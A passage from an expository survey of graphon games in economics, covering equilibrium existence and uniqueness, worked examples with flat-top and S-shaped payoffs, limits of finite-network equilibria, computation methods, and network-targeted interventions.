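| | Otsuka, existence | Parise and Ozdaglar, existence | Parise and Ozdaglar, uniqueness |
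|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff in own action | continuous, quasi-concave | differentiable, strongly concave | differentiable, strongly concave |
| Effect of the aggregate | continuous | marginal payoff changes at a limited rate | marginal payoff changes at a limited rate |
| Action sets | convex, weakly compact | convex, closed, inside one bounded set | convex, closed, may be unbounded |
| One action consists of | possibly infinitely many numbers | finitely many numbers | finitely many numbers |
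| Largest eigenvalue | any | any | below α_U/ℓ_U |
| Equilibria | at least one | at least one | exactly one |

Otsuka notes that Rokade and Parise had already proved existence for continuous, quasi-concave payoffs when actions are single numbers. Otsuka's version allows an action to be a whole path, such as spending over a year, but payoffs must then be continuous in the weak sense. Quadratic cost, the most common cost function in the field, does not meet this requirement when actions are paths. For example, a path that alternates between 0 and 2 faster and faster converges weakly to the constant path 1, since its average over any stretch of time approaches 1. But the quadratic cost of a path s, the average of s²/2 over time, is 1 on every alternating path and only ½ on the constant one. The contraction proof can handle this cost.

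The strategy sets still need to be compact. Without a limit on effort, a game of complements may have no equilibrium even if payoffs are strongly concave, as on the three-player line at δ = 0.8.

The limits on players' actions need not share a common bound, however. If player t can choose anything up to 1/√t, the limits grow without bound as t approaches 0, but their average is 2 and the theorem applies. If the limits are 1/t, their average is infinite. When every player prefers more to less, each chooses 1/t, so no aggregate is finite and there is no equilibrium.

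### The fixed-point argument

Otsuka's proof looks for a profile in which every player's action belongs to that player's set of best responses.

1. Fix a player t and an aggregate e, and let B(t, e) be the set of best responses. Compactness and continuity ensure that it contains at least one action, and quasi-concavity makes it convex. It also has a closedness property. If aggregates e_n approach e, and best responses a_n to them approach a, then a is a best response to e. Otherwise some other action would beat a against e and, by continuity, would also beat a_n against e_n for large n.
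2. Take any profile g. Player t faces the aggregate (Wg)(t). The measurability assumptions make it possible to pick one best response for each player so that the picks form a profile with well-defined integrals. Let φ(g) be the set of all profiles obtained this way. It is nonempty, and it is convex because each B(t, e) is.
3. Call a sequence of profiles weakly convergent if its average over every group of players converges. In this sense the set of all profiles is compact. For example, the profiles that alternate between 0 and 1 over ever shorter intervals converge weakly to ½. Whenever profiles converge weakly, each player's aggregate converges too.
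4. Suppose that g_n converges weakly to g, that f_n converges weakly to f, and that each f_n is in φ(g_n). Then f is in φ(g). The difficulty is that a single player's action may jump between 0 and 1 for ever as n grows. But suitable weighted averages of the later profiles f_n, f_{n+1}, … converge to f for almost every player. For large n, all of player t's actions in these profiles lie in or very near the interval B(t, (Wg)(t)). So do their averages, and so f(t) lies in the interval.
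5. The Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem says that a set-valued map with these properties, on a compact convex set, has a point that belongs to its own image. A profile f in φ(f) is an equilibrium.

The proof needs quasi-concavity mainly in step 4. It makes each player's set of best responses an interval, so an average of best responses is also a best response. If everyone instead had the payoff (a − ½)² on [0, 1], the best responses would be 0 and 1. The alternating profiles would consist entirely of best responses, but in their weak limit everyone would play ½, the worst possible action.

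The same theorem covers finite games. Otsuka replaces the interval with a finite set of equally weighted players, and every assumption still makes sense.

Banach's theorem cannot replace the last step because it applies to functions, which return a single point for each input, and φ returns a set. Carmona and colleagues apply the theorem only after assuming that every player has a single best response. In 1969 Sam Nadler extended the theorem to set-valued contractions, but his extension guarantees only that a fixed point exists. The fixed point need not be unique, because two different points can belong to the same image.

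### A payoff with a flat top

Otsuka's example takes the linear-quadratic payoff with no standalone return, cuts it at its peak and inserts a flat stretch of width 1. With interaction strength λ ≥ 0 and actions between 0 and L, the payoff is

- −a²/2 + λea if a is below λe,
- λ²e²/2 if a is between λe and λe + 1,
- −(a − 1)²/2 + λe(a − 1) if a is above λe + 1.

This function is differentiable and concave, and the marginal payoff changes by at most λ per unit change in the aggregate. It meets all of Parise and Ozdaglar's requirements on payoffs except strong concavity, which fails because the marginal payoff is zero all along the flat stretch. Every action from λe to λe + 1 that lies within the limits is a best response to e.

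Let g(t), a number between 0 and 1, be player t's position on the flat stretch. An equilibrium then solves

s = g + λWs.

This is the equation for a linear-quadratic game in which g replaces the standalone returns. Its solution is the series g + λWg + λ²W²g + …, which converges if λ‖W‖∞ < 1, where ‖W‖∞ is the highest value of the graphon. So every choice of g produces an equilibrium if L is large enough, and different choices produce different equilibria.

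For a worked case, let W(t, s) = √t√s and λ = ½. Player t's aggregate is √t × c, where c is the integral of √s times player s's action over the whole population. Substituting the equilibrium equation into this integral gives c = G + c/4, where G is the integral of √s g(s). Hence c = 4G/3, and

s(t) = g(t) + (2/3)G√t.

If every player chooses the lowest action in the flat stretch, G is 0 and every action is 0. If every player chooses the highest, G is 2/3 and the equilibrium action is 1 + (4/9)√t. As a check, the best-connected player, t = 1, has c = 8/9 and a flat stretch from 4/9 to 13/9. The formula gives this player the action 13/9, the upper end of the stretch.

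| Position on the flat stretch | Action of player t | Average action |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the bottom | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone in the middle | 0.5 + 0.22√t | 0.65 |
| Players below t = ½ at the top, the rest at the bottom | 1 + 0.16√t below ½, 0.16√t above | 0.60 |
| Players above t = ½ at the top, the rest at the bottom | 0.29√t below ½, 1 + 0.29√t above | 0.69 |
| Everyone at the top | 1 + 0.44√t | 1.30 |

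With L = 2 all these actions are feasible, and some g produces each equilibrium. Efforts are complements here, so the first and last rows are the smallest and largest equilibria. Each player is indifferent among actions on the flat stretch, but neighbours benefit when the player chooses a higher one. Player t earns about 0.1t in the last row and nothing in the first.

Interaction in this game is weak. The largest eigenvalue of the graphon is ½, so interaction strength times eigenvalue is ¼, far below the limit of 1. Weakening the interaction further does not make the equilibrium unique. Even at λ = 0, where players ignore one another, any profile with actions between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium. The multiplicity comes from the flat top of the payoff, so no bound on the network can remove it. In the quartic game, by contrast, each player had a unique best response, but it changed too fast near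 zero.

The eigenvalue still limits how far apart the equilibria can be. If two equilibria have positions g and h, their difference equals g − h plus λW applied to that difference, so the distance D between them satisfies D ≤ 1 + D/4, which gives D ≤ 4/3. The first and last rows of the table are 1.30 apart. If the flat stretch had width 0.01, the bound would be 0.013 and the multiplicity would hardly matter.

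The multiplicity created by a flat top can also disappear under small changes to the payoff. Subtracting a small term εa²/2 from everyone's payoff changes the best response to λe/(1 + ε), which leaves zero as the only equilibrium. Adding a small term εa instead changes it to 1 + ε + λe, which leaves only the equilibrium in the last row, multiplied by 1 + ε. A modeller who assumes strict concavity for convenience has therefore picked one of these equilibria, perhaps without noticing. The multiple equilibria are at least not artefacts of the continuum, since Otsuka and *Graphon Games with Multiple Equilibria*, by Rokade and Parise, prove that equilibria of graphon games are limits of approximate equilibria on finite networks.

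### Dropping convexity in finite networks

Two linked players choose x and y between 0 and 1. The first earns (x − ½)(y − ½) and the second earns the negative of that, so the first wants to match and the second wants to differ. The only equilibrium is (½, ½). If they can choose only 0 or 1, the game is matching pennies. The players could randomise, but there is no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each player settles on a definite action, because one player always gains by switching.

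*Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (Pei, Cao and Zhang, 2026) studies such conflicts on networks. All players have the same m actions. Conformists earn one unit for each neighbour who takes the same action as they do, rebels earn one for each neighbour who takes a different action, and stubborn players never change theirs. If no conformist is linked to a rebel, the game has a potential and hence a pure equilibrium. A pure equilibrium also exists if, for some action, at least half of every conformist's neighbours are conformists or stubborn players committed to that action, because all the conformists can then choose it while the rebels adjust among themselves. If the network is a line or a ring and there are at least three actions, a pure equilibrium exists exactly when every conformist has a conformist or stubborn neighbour.

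A single pair of players can prevent a network game from having any pure equilibrium. Suppose a conformist and a rebel are linked, and all their other neighbours are stubborn and spread evenly over the m actions. These other neighbours give the pair no reason to prefer one action over another, so the conformist wants to match the rebel and the rebel wants to differ, as in matching pennies. One of the two always wants to switch, whatever the rest of the network does.

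Pei and colleagues prove that large random networks almost always contain such a pair. They assume that the average squared number of links per player stays bounded, that players' types are drawn independently and every type is possible, and that enough links join two players who each have few neighbours and a neighbour count that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by m. Each of these links then has some fixed chance of joining a bad pair, so the expected number of bad pairs grows in proportion to the population n. The probability that there are none shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

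How large the network must be depends heavily on its density. With three actions and a population of one quarter conformists, one quarter rebels and one half stubborn players, a random network has about one bad pair per 7,000 players if each player has four links, one per million with eight links, and one per seven billion with sixteen. Pei and colleagues also simulated such networks with up to 1,500 players, letting players respond one at a time from ten random starting points. They found pure equilibria less often as the networks grew, whether players had four, eight or sixteen links. Bad pairs are too rare at these sizes to explain the decline. Either larger clusters of conformists and rebels are also in conflict, or the procedure misses some equilibria. Pei and colleagues treat their frequencies as lower bounds.

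The theorem does not cover the dense networks that graphons describe, where the number of links per player grows with the population. Pei and colleagues' result for complete networks is more informative about them. With two actions and no stubborn players, a complete network has a pure equilibrium if there are more conformists than rebels, or if the total number of players is odd. In a complete network of 100 conformists and 150 rebels, a split of 125 to 125 is not an equilibrium, because each conformist has one more neighbour on the other side and wants to switch. At 126 to 124, some rebels want to leave the larger side. With one more rebel, a split of 126 to 125 is an equilibrium, provided all the conformists are on the larger side. One extra player can therefore decide whether a pure equilibrium exists, although nobody at the even split can gain more than one neighbour out of 249. In a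 continuum the even split is an exact equilibrium.

### Which graphons can do without convexity

Game theorists have studied this effect for decades in large games, where each player in a continuum responds to the distribution of actions across the whole population. Such games always have an equilibrium in which players may randomise. With finitely many actions they also have a pure equilibrium, a result that *The equilibrium properties of obvious strategy profiles in games with many players* (2024) credits to David Schmeidler (1973). Otsuka points out that the constant graphon W = 1 fits this setting, so convexity can be relaxed there under certain conditions on the set of players. Otsuka leaves open which other graphons allow this.

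Part of the answer follows from a theorem of Lyapunov on a continuum of players. Suppose each player has several best responses, and assign each player some average of them. The theorem lets us replace each player's average with an actual best response while keeping any finite list of population averages unchanged. For example, if everyone is indifferent between 0 and 1 and the average action must be 1/2, half the players can choose 1 and the other half 0. In a graphon made of finitely many communities, the local aggregates depend only on the average action in each community. On the graphon √t√s, they depend only on the number c. In both cases, we can fill in the gaps in the best-response sets, use Otsuka's argument to find an equilibrium of the filled-in game, and then pick actual best responses without changing anyone's aggregate. This gives a pure equilibrium even when actions are discrete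 or payoffs are not quasi-concave. The argument works whenever finitely many averages determine all the aggregates.

Without strict concavity, a graphon game may have no pure equilibrium. An example uses the location graphon W(x, y) = min(x, y)(1 − max(x, y)), for which no finite list of averages of the strategy profile determines every player's aggregate. Each homeowner, at position t in [0, 1] along a street, either plants a tree (s(t) = 1) or does not (s(t) = 0). Planting pays t(1 − t)/4 − z, where z = (Ws)(t) is the homeowner's aggregate, and not planting pays zero. The amount t(1 − t)/4 is the aggregate that would result if everyone planted half a tree, so planting pays −(Wh)(t), where h = s − ½. If s is a pure equilibrium, then (Wh)(t) is at most zero for almost everyone who plants, where h = ½, and at least zero for almost everyone who does not, where h = −½. The product h(t)(Wh)(t)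 is therefore almost never positive, and its integral is at most zero. But all the eigenvalues of this graphon are positive, so the integral must be positive because h is never zero. This contradiction shows that the game has no pure equilibrium.

The game has very good approximate equilibria. If the street is divided into 100 equal stretches and the homeowners in every second stretch plant, nobody can gain more than 1/160,000 by switching. By comparison, t(1 − t)/4 is 1/16 in the middle of the street. Finer divisions make the possible gain arbitrarily small. The exact equilibrium would need half the homeowners at every point to plant, but each point has only one homeowner.

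Khan, Rath, Sun and Yu attribute similar failures in large games to labeling the players with points of an interval. Their examples also build on matching pennies, and their remedy is a much richer set of players, called a saturated probability space. *The Necessity of Nowhere Equivalence* (2013) gives an exact condition for large games with a continuum of actions. Roughly, every group of players must contain a subgroup that cannot be singled out by the characteristics that affect payoffs. In the street example, it is enough to put a continuum of residents at each address and let half of them plant.

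## Approximating and computing equilibria when there are several

When the contraction factor ρ is below 1, the distance between any equilibrium of a sampled network game and the graphon equilibrium is at most the sampling error divided by 1 − ρ. When ρ is 1 or more, this bound gives no information. Finite and infinite games are still connected, but much more strongly in one direction than in the other.

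### An S-shaped response

Take the constant graphon W = p, actions between 0 and 1, and the payoff

U(s, z) = −s²/2 + s·b(z), where b(z) = 3z² − 2z³.

Each player's best response to an aggregate z is b(z). Its graph is S-shaped, flat at z = 0 and z = 1 and steepest at z = 1/2, where the slope is 1.5. Efforts are complements, but a few active neighbours provide hardly any incentive. The best response to an aggregate of 0.1, for example, is an effort of only 0.028.

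All players face the same aggregate, so they all choose the same effort, and in equilibrium z = p·b(z). One solution is z = 0. Dividing by z leaves 2z² − 3z + 1/p = 0, whose solutions are

z = (3 ± √(9 − 8/p))/4.

The number of equilibria therefore depends on p.

- For p below 2/3, the contraction factor 1.5p is below 1, and zero is the only equilibrium.
- For p from 2/3 up to 8/9, the contraction condition fails, but the square root has no real value and zero is still the only equilibrium.
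- At p = 8/9, a second equilibrium appears at z = 3/4, with an effort of 27/32, or about 0.84.
- For p above 8/9, there are three equilibria.

At p = 0.9 the square root is 1/3, the three aggregates are 0, 2/3 and 5/6, and the efforts are 0, 0.74 and 0.93. If everyone best-responds repeatedly, each round multiplies a small deviation from an equilibrium by the slope of p·b(z) there. This slope is 0 at the lowest equilibrium, 1.2 at the middle one and 0.75 at the highest, so the middle equilibrium is unstable. Efforts that start slightly below it fall to zero, and efforts that start slightly above it rise to 0.93.

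### Limits of finite equilibria

A finite version of this game has N players, each linked to every other player with weight p and not to themselves. Each player's aggregate is the weighted sum of the others' efforts, divided by N. Two players cannot choose different efforts in equilibrium, because the one who did more would face the lower aggregate and so would want to do less. If everyone chooses s, each aggregate is p(1 − 1/N)s, so the finite game has the same equilibria as a graphon game with density p(1 − 1/N). For p = 0.9, this density reaches exactly 8/9 at N = 81.

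| Players (p = 0.9) | Lowest equilibrium | Middle equilibrium | Highest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or fewer | 0 | none | none |
| 81 | 0 | 0.844 | same as the middle one |
| 100 | 0 | 0.801 | 0.883 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.745 | 0.923 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.741 | 0.926 |
| Continuum | 0 | 0.741 | 0.926 |

Each column approaches an equilibrium of the graphon game. *Graphon Games with Multiple Equilibria*, by Rokade and Parise, proves more generally that if the equilibria of network games sampled from a graphon game converge to some profile, that profile is an equilibrium of the graphon game with probability 1.

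Limits of finite-game equilibria are equilibria of the graphon game mainly because of continuity. If the finite equilibria converged to a profile that was not an equilibrium of the graphon game, some positive share of the players, say 5 per cent, could gain at least some fixed amount, say 0.01, by changing their action. As the networks grow, actions, aggregates and payoffs all approach their values in the graphon game, so in every large enough finite game almost all of these players could still gain 0.005. This is impossible because the finite profiles are equilibria. The same argument works for approximate equilibria if the possible gains from deviating shrink to zero as the networks grow.

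Otsuka proves a version without sampling. If a sequence of network games converges to a graphon game, and equilibria or increasingly accurate approximate equilibria of those games also converge, then their limit is always an equilibrium of the graphon game, not merely with probability 1. But Otsuka's definition of convergence is demanding, because the weight of the link between almost every pair of positions must approach the graphon's value there. Networks sampled from the constant graphon 0.9 don't meet this condition, since every weight is 0 or 1, so Otsuka's theorem does not cover them, while the result of Rokade and Parise does. Otsuka chose this definition because graph theorists' usual one, which compares the total weight of links between groups of players, is hard to combine with payoffs and strategies.

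Both theorems assume that the finite equilibria converge, but this can fail. At p = 0.9, players may choose 0 in one network and 0.93 in the next. *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game limit* (Lacker, 2018) studies a similar problem for mean field games. It proves that every limit of finite equilibria is an equilibrium of the infinite game, even if that game has several, provided that we use a weaker definition of equilibrium that allows extra randomness. For instance, the limit may be a coin toss between two ordinary equilibria.

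If a graphon game has only one equilibrium, the equilibria of the finite games approach it as the number of players grows, even if the contraction condition fails. For example, at p = 0.8 the contraction factor is 1.2 and the only equilibrium is zero. Best responses are single-valued and continuous here, so the compactness argument from the existence proof applies, and every sequence of finite equilibria has a convergent subsequence. Its limit must be an equilibrium of the graphon game, so it must be zero. All finite equilibria therefore approach zero, but without the contraction condition we lose the explicit error bound.

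### Why the converse is weak

Conversely, every equilibrium of the graphon game is the limit of ε-Nash equilibria of finite games. Rokade and Parise prove this with probability 1 for sampled networks, and Otsuka proves it for every sequence of network games that converges in the sense above. In Otsuka's theorem, ε shrinks to zero along the sequence, and a profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium if all but a share ε of the players can gain at most ε by deviating.

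This direction follows almost directly from continuity. Otsuka shows that any profiles of the finite games that converge to an equilibrium of the graphon game are ε-Nash equilibria, with ε going to zero. Such profiles always exist, because one can divide the continuum of players into N equal intervals and give each finite player the average action in one interval. The theorem does not require the profiles to be exact Nash equilibria of the finite games, or to be close to one.

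The S-shaped game shows how little an ε-Nash equilibrium can tell us. The payoff can be rewritten as

U(s, z) = b(z)²/2 − (s − b(z))²/2,

so a player whose action is 0.01 away from the best response loses only 0.00005. In the graphon game with p = 0.9, every profile in which all players choose the same effort between 0.68 and 0.97 is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.0001. Payoffs in this range are mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, so the possible gain is well below a thousandth of what players earn. With 80 players, zero is the only exact equilibrium, yet if everyone chooses 0.74 or everyone chooses 0.93, nobody can gain as much as 0.0001 by deviating.

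*Strict pure strategy Nash equilibria in large finite-player games* (Carmona and Podczeck, 2021) gives a starker example. Each of n players chooses a number between 0 and 1, and everyone's payoff is the average choice, including their own. Choosing 1 is always strictly better than anything else, so in every finite game the only exact equilibrium is for everyone to choose 1. But one player can raise the average by at most 1/n, so everyone choosing 0 is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1/n. With a continuum of players, no single player affects the average, so every profile is an exact equilibrium.

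Other work extends the converse but does not strengthen it in this respect. *A Label-State Formulation of Stochastic Graphon Games and Approximate Equilibria on Large Networks* (2022) uses graphon equilibria to construct approximate equilibria on any sequence of networks that converges in the graph-theoretic sense, including sampled networks whose links are 0 or 1. Players hold different positions in such networks, so their possible gains from deviating can differ.

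### Equilibria that exist only in the limit

At p = 8/9, the graphon game has an equilibrium in which everyone chooses 0.84. The finite game on the complete network with weight 8/9 has density (8/9)(1 − 1/N), which is below 8/9 for every N, so its only equilibrium is zero. The graphon equilibrium is still a limit of ε-Nash equilibria, as the theorem implies. In the game with 100 players, if all choose 0.84, a player who deviates can gain about 0.00004, or one ten-thousandth of the payoff.

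If the 100 players repeatedly respond to one another, this tiny incentive eventually moves them far away. Effort falls by less than 0.01 in the first round and is still 0.72 after ten rounds, but it is below 0.02 after twenty. The decline takes longer in larger populations because the players come closer to a true equilibrium on the way down.

At any large N, only about 2 per cent of networks sampled from the constant graphon 8/9 have a positive equilibrium, which is near 0.84. Leaving out self-links lowers the density by 0.89/N, and random variation in the number of links gives the density a standard deviation of 0.44/N. Differences between players' numbers of links have two further effects of order 1/N, which cancel. A positive equilibrium therefore exists only if the number of links is about two standard deviations above its mean.

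This problem does not arise at p = 0.9. Near an equilibrium where the slope of p·b(z) is not 1, one can use the slope to correct each guess, as Newton's method does. This correction is a contraction close to the equilibrium, even if the best-response map is not, and it remains one when the network changes slightly. Every large enough network sampled at density 0.9 therefore has exactly one equilibrium close to each of the three, including the unstable one. On a general graphon with smooth best responses, the corresponding requirement is that 1 is not an eigenvalue of the linearised best-response map at the equilibrium.

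The result for the unstable equilibrium depends on actions that can vary smoothly. *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit* (Nutz, San Martin and Tan, 2018) studies a bank run in which each depositor either stays or withdraws. A depositor withdraws once a private signal of trouble, plus a constant c times the fraction of others who have already withdrawn, reaches a threshold. In the infinite game, the share of depositors who withdraw must lie where a response curve crosses the diagonal, as in the S-shaped example, and the results depend on how the curve crosses.

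- Where the curve is less steep than the diagonal, the equilibrium is a limit of exact equilibria with n depositors.
- Where it is sufficiently steeper, the equilibrium is not such a limit on its own and can appear only as one part of a random mixture.
- Where the curve only touches the diagonal, as the S-shaped example does at p = 8/9, the equilibrium may or may not be a limit.

The steep case fails because of the gaps between signals. For exactly k depositors to withdraw in equilibrium, no signal can fall in a certain window of width c/n, because a depositor with a signal there would also withdraw if k others had. The expected number of signals in the window equals the slope of the response curve, which is above 1 at an unstable equilibrium. Whether some nearby k has an empty window therefore depends on chance, even with millions of depositors.

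Finite games can also be used to select one equilibrium of an infinite game. *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (2018) studies a game in which each player is in one of two states. According to Nutz and colleagues, each finite version has a single equilibrium, and these equilibria converge to an equilibrium of the infinite game as the number of players grows. For some parameter values the infinite game has another equilibrium, which is not a limit of finite equilibria.

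### Otsuka's open question

Otsuka leaves open whether every Nash equilibrium of every graphon game is the limit of exact Nash equilibria along at least one sequence of finite network games that approaches the graphon game. The complete networks with weight 8/9 show that this can fail for a particular sequence. In that example, raising each weight to (8/9)N/(N − 1), which is possible with N ≥ 9 players, makes up for the missing links to oneself, so everyone choosing 27/32 is an exact equilibrium for every such N.

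Carmona and Podczeck answer the corresponding question positively for anonymous games, where each player responds to the distribution of everyone's actions. They assume that payoffs are twice differentiable and that best responses lie in the interior of the action sets. They change the payoffs slightly so that every player has a single best response in equilibrium, which makes the equilibrium robust enough to persist in nearby finite games.

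Equilibria of graphon games can also be approximated by exact equilibria of finite games if payoffs may change along the sequence, which Otsuka's definition of convergence allows. The construction starts from the ε-Nash equilibria that the converse theorem provides. Let z_i be player i's aggregate in one of them, and let g_i be the most that this player could gain by deviating. For every aggregate z, the construction caps the player's payoff at the highest payoff available at z minus g_i. This changes the payoff by at most g_i and preserves continuity and quasi-concavity. At z_i, the player's current action reaches the cap, so it becomes an exact best response. As the games grow, g_i goes to zero for almost every player, so the altered games still converge to the same graphon game.

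This answer adds little to the ε-Nash result, since it only hides each player's small gain under a flat top. A more demanding version keeps the payoffs fixed and lets only the network vary. If nobody is linked to themselves and weights cannot exceed 1, the answer to that version is no. Take the graphon W = 1 and the best response b(8z/9), so that everyone choosing 27/32 is again an equilibrium. In any finite network, the highest effort M satisfies

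M ≤ b((8/9)(1 − 1/N)M).

For positive M, the right-hand side is always less than M, so the only equilibrium is zero. No sequence of such networks has exact equilibria that approach 27/32.

### Computing every equilibrium

When the best-response map is a contraction, repeated best responses converge to the only equilibrium from any starting point. In the S-shaped game at p = 0.9, they converge to 0.93 from full effort, with the error eventually shrinking by a quarter each round, and they stay at zero if they start there. They reach the middle equilibrium, 0.74, only if they start at it. Newton's method can find the middle equilibrium from a nearby guess, but finding one equilibrium does not show how many others there are.

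Rokade and Parise provide methods for computing the equilibria of two broad classes of graphon games, those with a low-rank graphon and a polynomial best response, and those with a stochastic block model and finitely many actions. In both, a short list of numbers determines every player's aggregate, so one can search for those numbers instead of a whole profile.

A graphon has rank m if it has m nonzero eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_m. With eigenfunctions ψ_1, …, ψ_m, it equals the sum of λ_k ψ_k(x)ψ_k(y), and player x's aggregate is

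z(x) = λ_1 c_1 ψ_1(x) + … + λ_m c_m ψ_m(x), where c_k = ∫ ψ_k(y) s(y) dy.

Replacing s(y) with the best response b(z(y)) gives one equation for each c_k. If b is a polynomial of degree d, each equation is a polynomial equation of degree at most d in the m unknowns. Its coefficients are integrals of products of eigenfunctions. One can then search for all the solutions with computer algebra. By Bézout's theorem, there are at most d^m of them unless they form a continuous range.

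For rank one, write W(x, y) = f(x)f(y). Player x's aggregate is then c·f(x), where c is the integral of f(y)s(y). With the S-shaped response, c must satisfy

c = 3m_3 c² − 2m_4 c³,

where m_3 and m_4 are the averages of f³ and f⁴ over the population. Zero is always a solution, and there are positive ones exactly when 9m_3² ≥ 8m_4. On the constant graphon this condition is p ≥ 8/9. If instead f(x) = x^0.05, every player has a different expected number of links, and the solutions for c are 0, 0.67 and 0.89. In the highest equilibrium, the player at x = 0.01 chooses 0.80 and the player at x = 1 chooses 0.97. One cubic equation thus gives the action of every player in the continuum.

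With two communities of equal size, a link rate of 1 within them and 0.8 across, there are two unknown aggregates and two cubic equations,

z_1 = 0.5b(z_1) + 0.4b(z_2), z_2 = 0.4b(z_1) + 0.5b(z_2).

The two equations have nine solutions, counting repeated and complex ones, but only three are possible aggregates, so six must be discarded from the output of a solver that lists them all. Subtracting one equation from the other gives z_1 − z_2 = 0.1(b(z_1) − b(z_2)). Since b changes at most 1.5 times as fast as z in the allowed range, z_1 and z_2 must be equal. The equilibria are therefore the three from the constant graphon with p = 0.9.

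The polynomial has to match the response over the whole range of aggregates, which excludes most games with a cap on effort. The response min(10, 1 + 0.8z), for example, is linear up to the cap and constant after it. Many graphons also have infinitely many eigenvalues, but one can keep only the largest. For the location graphon, whose largest eigenvalue is 0.101, keeping the first three omits none larger than 0.0063. The equilibria of the simplified game are then approximate equilibria of the original. But if the original has an equilibrium like the one at p = 8/9, even a small truncation can remove it or split it into two.

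A stochastic block model is a graphon made of finitely many communities. *Stochastic Graphon Games with Jumps and Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes a game on such a graphon as one between finitely many types of player. If all members of a community have the same payoff, they share one aggregate and therefore one set of best responses. With finitely many actions, the members either all choose the same best action or split among several equally good ones. One can go through each combination of these cases across communities, solve for the unknown shares, and check that no player would gain by switching.

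Consider the school with communities of 75 and 25 per cent and link rates of 0.8 within them and 0.1 across. Pupils decide whether to join a new messaging service. A pupil who joins earns z − 0.15, where z is the number of friends who have joined divided by the number of pupils in the school, and a pupil who does not join earns nothing. If shares l_1 and l_2 of the two communities join, the aggregates are

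z_1 = 0.6l_1 + 0.025l_2, z_2 = 0.075l_1 + 0.2l_2.

In each community, nobody joins, everybody joins, or the pupils are indifferent because the aggregate is exactly 0.15. This makes nine cases, each with at most two linear equations. All nine are equilibria.

| Large community | Small community: nobody joins | Small community: indifferent | Small community: everybody joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins | 0%, 0% | 0%, 75% | 0%, 100% |
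| Indifferent | 25%, 0% | 22%, 67% | 21%, 100% |
| Everybody joins | 100%, 0% | 100%, 37.5% | 100%, 100% |

(Each entry shows the share that joins in the large community, then in the small one.)

The four equilibria in the corners remain exact equilibria in real schools. In a sampled school of 1,000 pupils, a pupil's aggregate would have to differ from its expected value by about eight standard deviations or more to change that pupil's decision. The other five become only approximate equilibria. If a random quarter of the large community joins, everyone in that community has an aggregate near 0.15 and little to gain by switching. But pupils who happen to have more friends among the members would want to join and the rest would not, and each switch changes the incentives of others.

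Neither method needs more computation as the population grows, but both need much more as the number of communities or the rank increases. With two actions and K communities there are up to 3^K cases, which is 59,049 for ten communities and about 3.5 billion for twenty. The bound on the number of solutions to the polynomial equations grows just as fast when b is a cubic and the rank is K. A contraction on K communities needs only about K² multiplications per round, and with the factor of 0.48 from the earlier school example, 19 rounds reduce the error by a factor of a million. If best responses are linear, no iteration is needed. In the beach-towel game of Carmona and colleagues, the equilibrium is (1/3)(I − W/3)^(−1) applied to the constant function 1, which for K communities means solving K linear equations once.

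## What interventions and estimation need from uniqueness

Applied work on network games rarely searches for every equilibrium. Planners who design subsidies and researchers who measure how friends influence one another usually rely on a formula that gives one equilibrium for each set of payoffs. The formula is safe to use if the eigenvalue conditions hold, but otherwise its results can be badly misleading.

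### Targeting incentives on a known network

Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, study a planner who can change each player's standalone return θ_i before the game starts. The squared changes can sum to at most a budget C, so doubling a change uses four times as much of the budget. The planner maximises the sum of equilibrium payoffs. With linear-quadratic payoffs, each player earns s_i²/2 in equilibrium, so this is equivalent to maximising the sum of squared equilibrium actions.

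Galeotti and colleagues assume that influence is mutual, that the eigenvalues λ_k of the network are all different, and that δ times the largest absolute eigenvalue is below 1. They then split the returns into patterns, one for each eigenvalue. Let b_k be the amount of pattern k in the original returns and y_k the amount the planner adds. For complements, the sum of payoffs is

½ × the sum over k of (b_k + y_k)²/(1 − δλ_k)²,

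and for substitutes the minus sign becomes a plus. The best policy is

y_k = b_k w_k/(μ − w_k), where w_k = 1/(2(1 − δλ_k)²)

and μ is the number that makes the policy use the whole budget.

With complements, the policy favours the pattern with the largest eigenvalue, and as the budget grows it approaches a multiple of that pattern. On the three-player line, the middle player then gets √2 times as much as each end player. Galeotti and colleagues give a budget above which using just a multiple of that pattern is nearly optimal. On the line with δ = 0.5 and θ = 1, this comes within 5 per cent of the best total once the budget C exceeds about 1.06.

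With substitutes, the policy favours the pattern with the lowest eigenvalue, which raises some players' returns and lowers their neighbours'. For two linked players with δ = 0.5 and θ = 1, adding one unit to both returns raises each effort by 2/3, while adding one unit to the first return and subtracting one from the second moves the efforts by 2 in opposite directions. The best policy spends the first 0.03 of the budget C on equal increases and the rest on raising one return and lowering the other by the same amount. When C reaches 0.31, the second player's effort falls to zero.

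Galeotti and colleagues allow negative actions, and they note that if actions cannot fall below zero, their results hold only up to some budget. For substitutes on a connected network, this limit is always finite, because the eigenvector for the lowest eigenvalue has both positive and negative entries, and a large enough multiple of it pushes someone's action below zero.

If actions can take any value, the equilibrium equations have a single solution whenever I − δG is invertible, even above the threshold. The policy formula also needs that solution to be stable, which the eigenvalue assumption guarantees. For two substitutes with δ = 2, for example, a planner using the formula would base predictions on an unstable equilibrium, in which a subsidy to one player lowers that player's effort.

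A planner may also be able to change the links. In *Welfare and Distributional Effects of Joint Intervention in Networks* (2022), the planner first chooses the network and then spends the rest of the budget on returns, so the second stage is a version of the problem above.

The uniqueness condition has to hold on every network the planner considers. On the three-player line with δ = 0.5, for example, adding a link between the two end players raises the largest eigenvalue from 1.41 to 2. Each player would then have to choose 1 plus their own effort, so no equilibrium exists without a cap on effort.

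### Targeting from a graphon

The formula of Galeotti and colleagues requires a full map of the network. Parise and Ozdaglar cite an estimate that mapping 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000 and take more than eight months. They propose solving the planner's problem on the graphon instead, by choosing a function that gives the amount to add to the return of a player at each position x. Each real player then gets the amount for their position, rescaled so that the policy uses exactly the budget.

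They prove that this policy's shortfall from the best possible average payoff goes to zero as the network grows, at the same slow rate as in their convergence theorem. The proof assumes the contraction condition, bounded actions and a sufficiently regular policy function. If the graphon has R nonzero eigenvalues and payoffs are linear-quadratic with complements, the planner needs to choose only R + 1 numbers, however many players there are.

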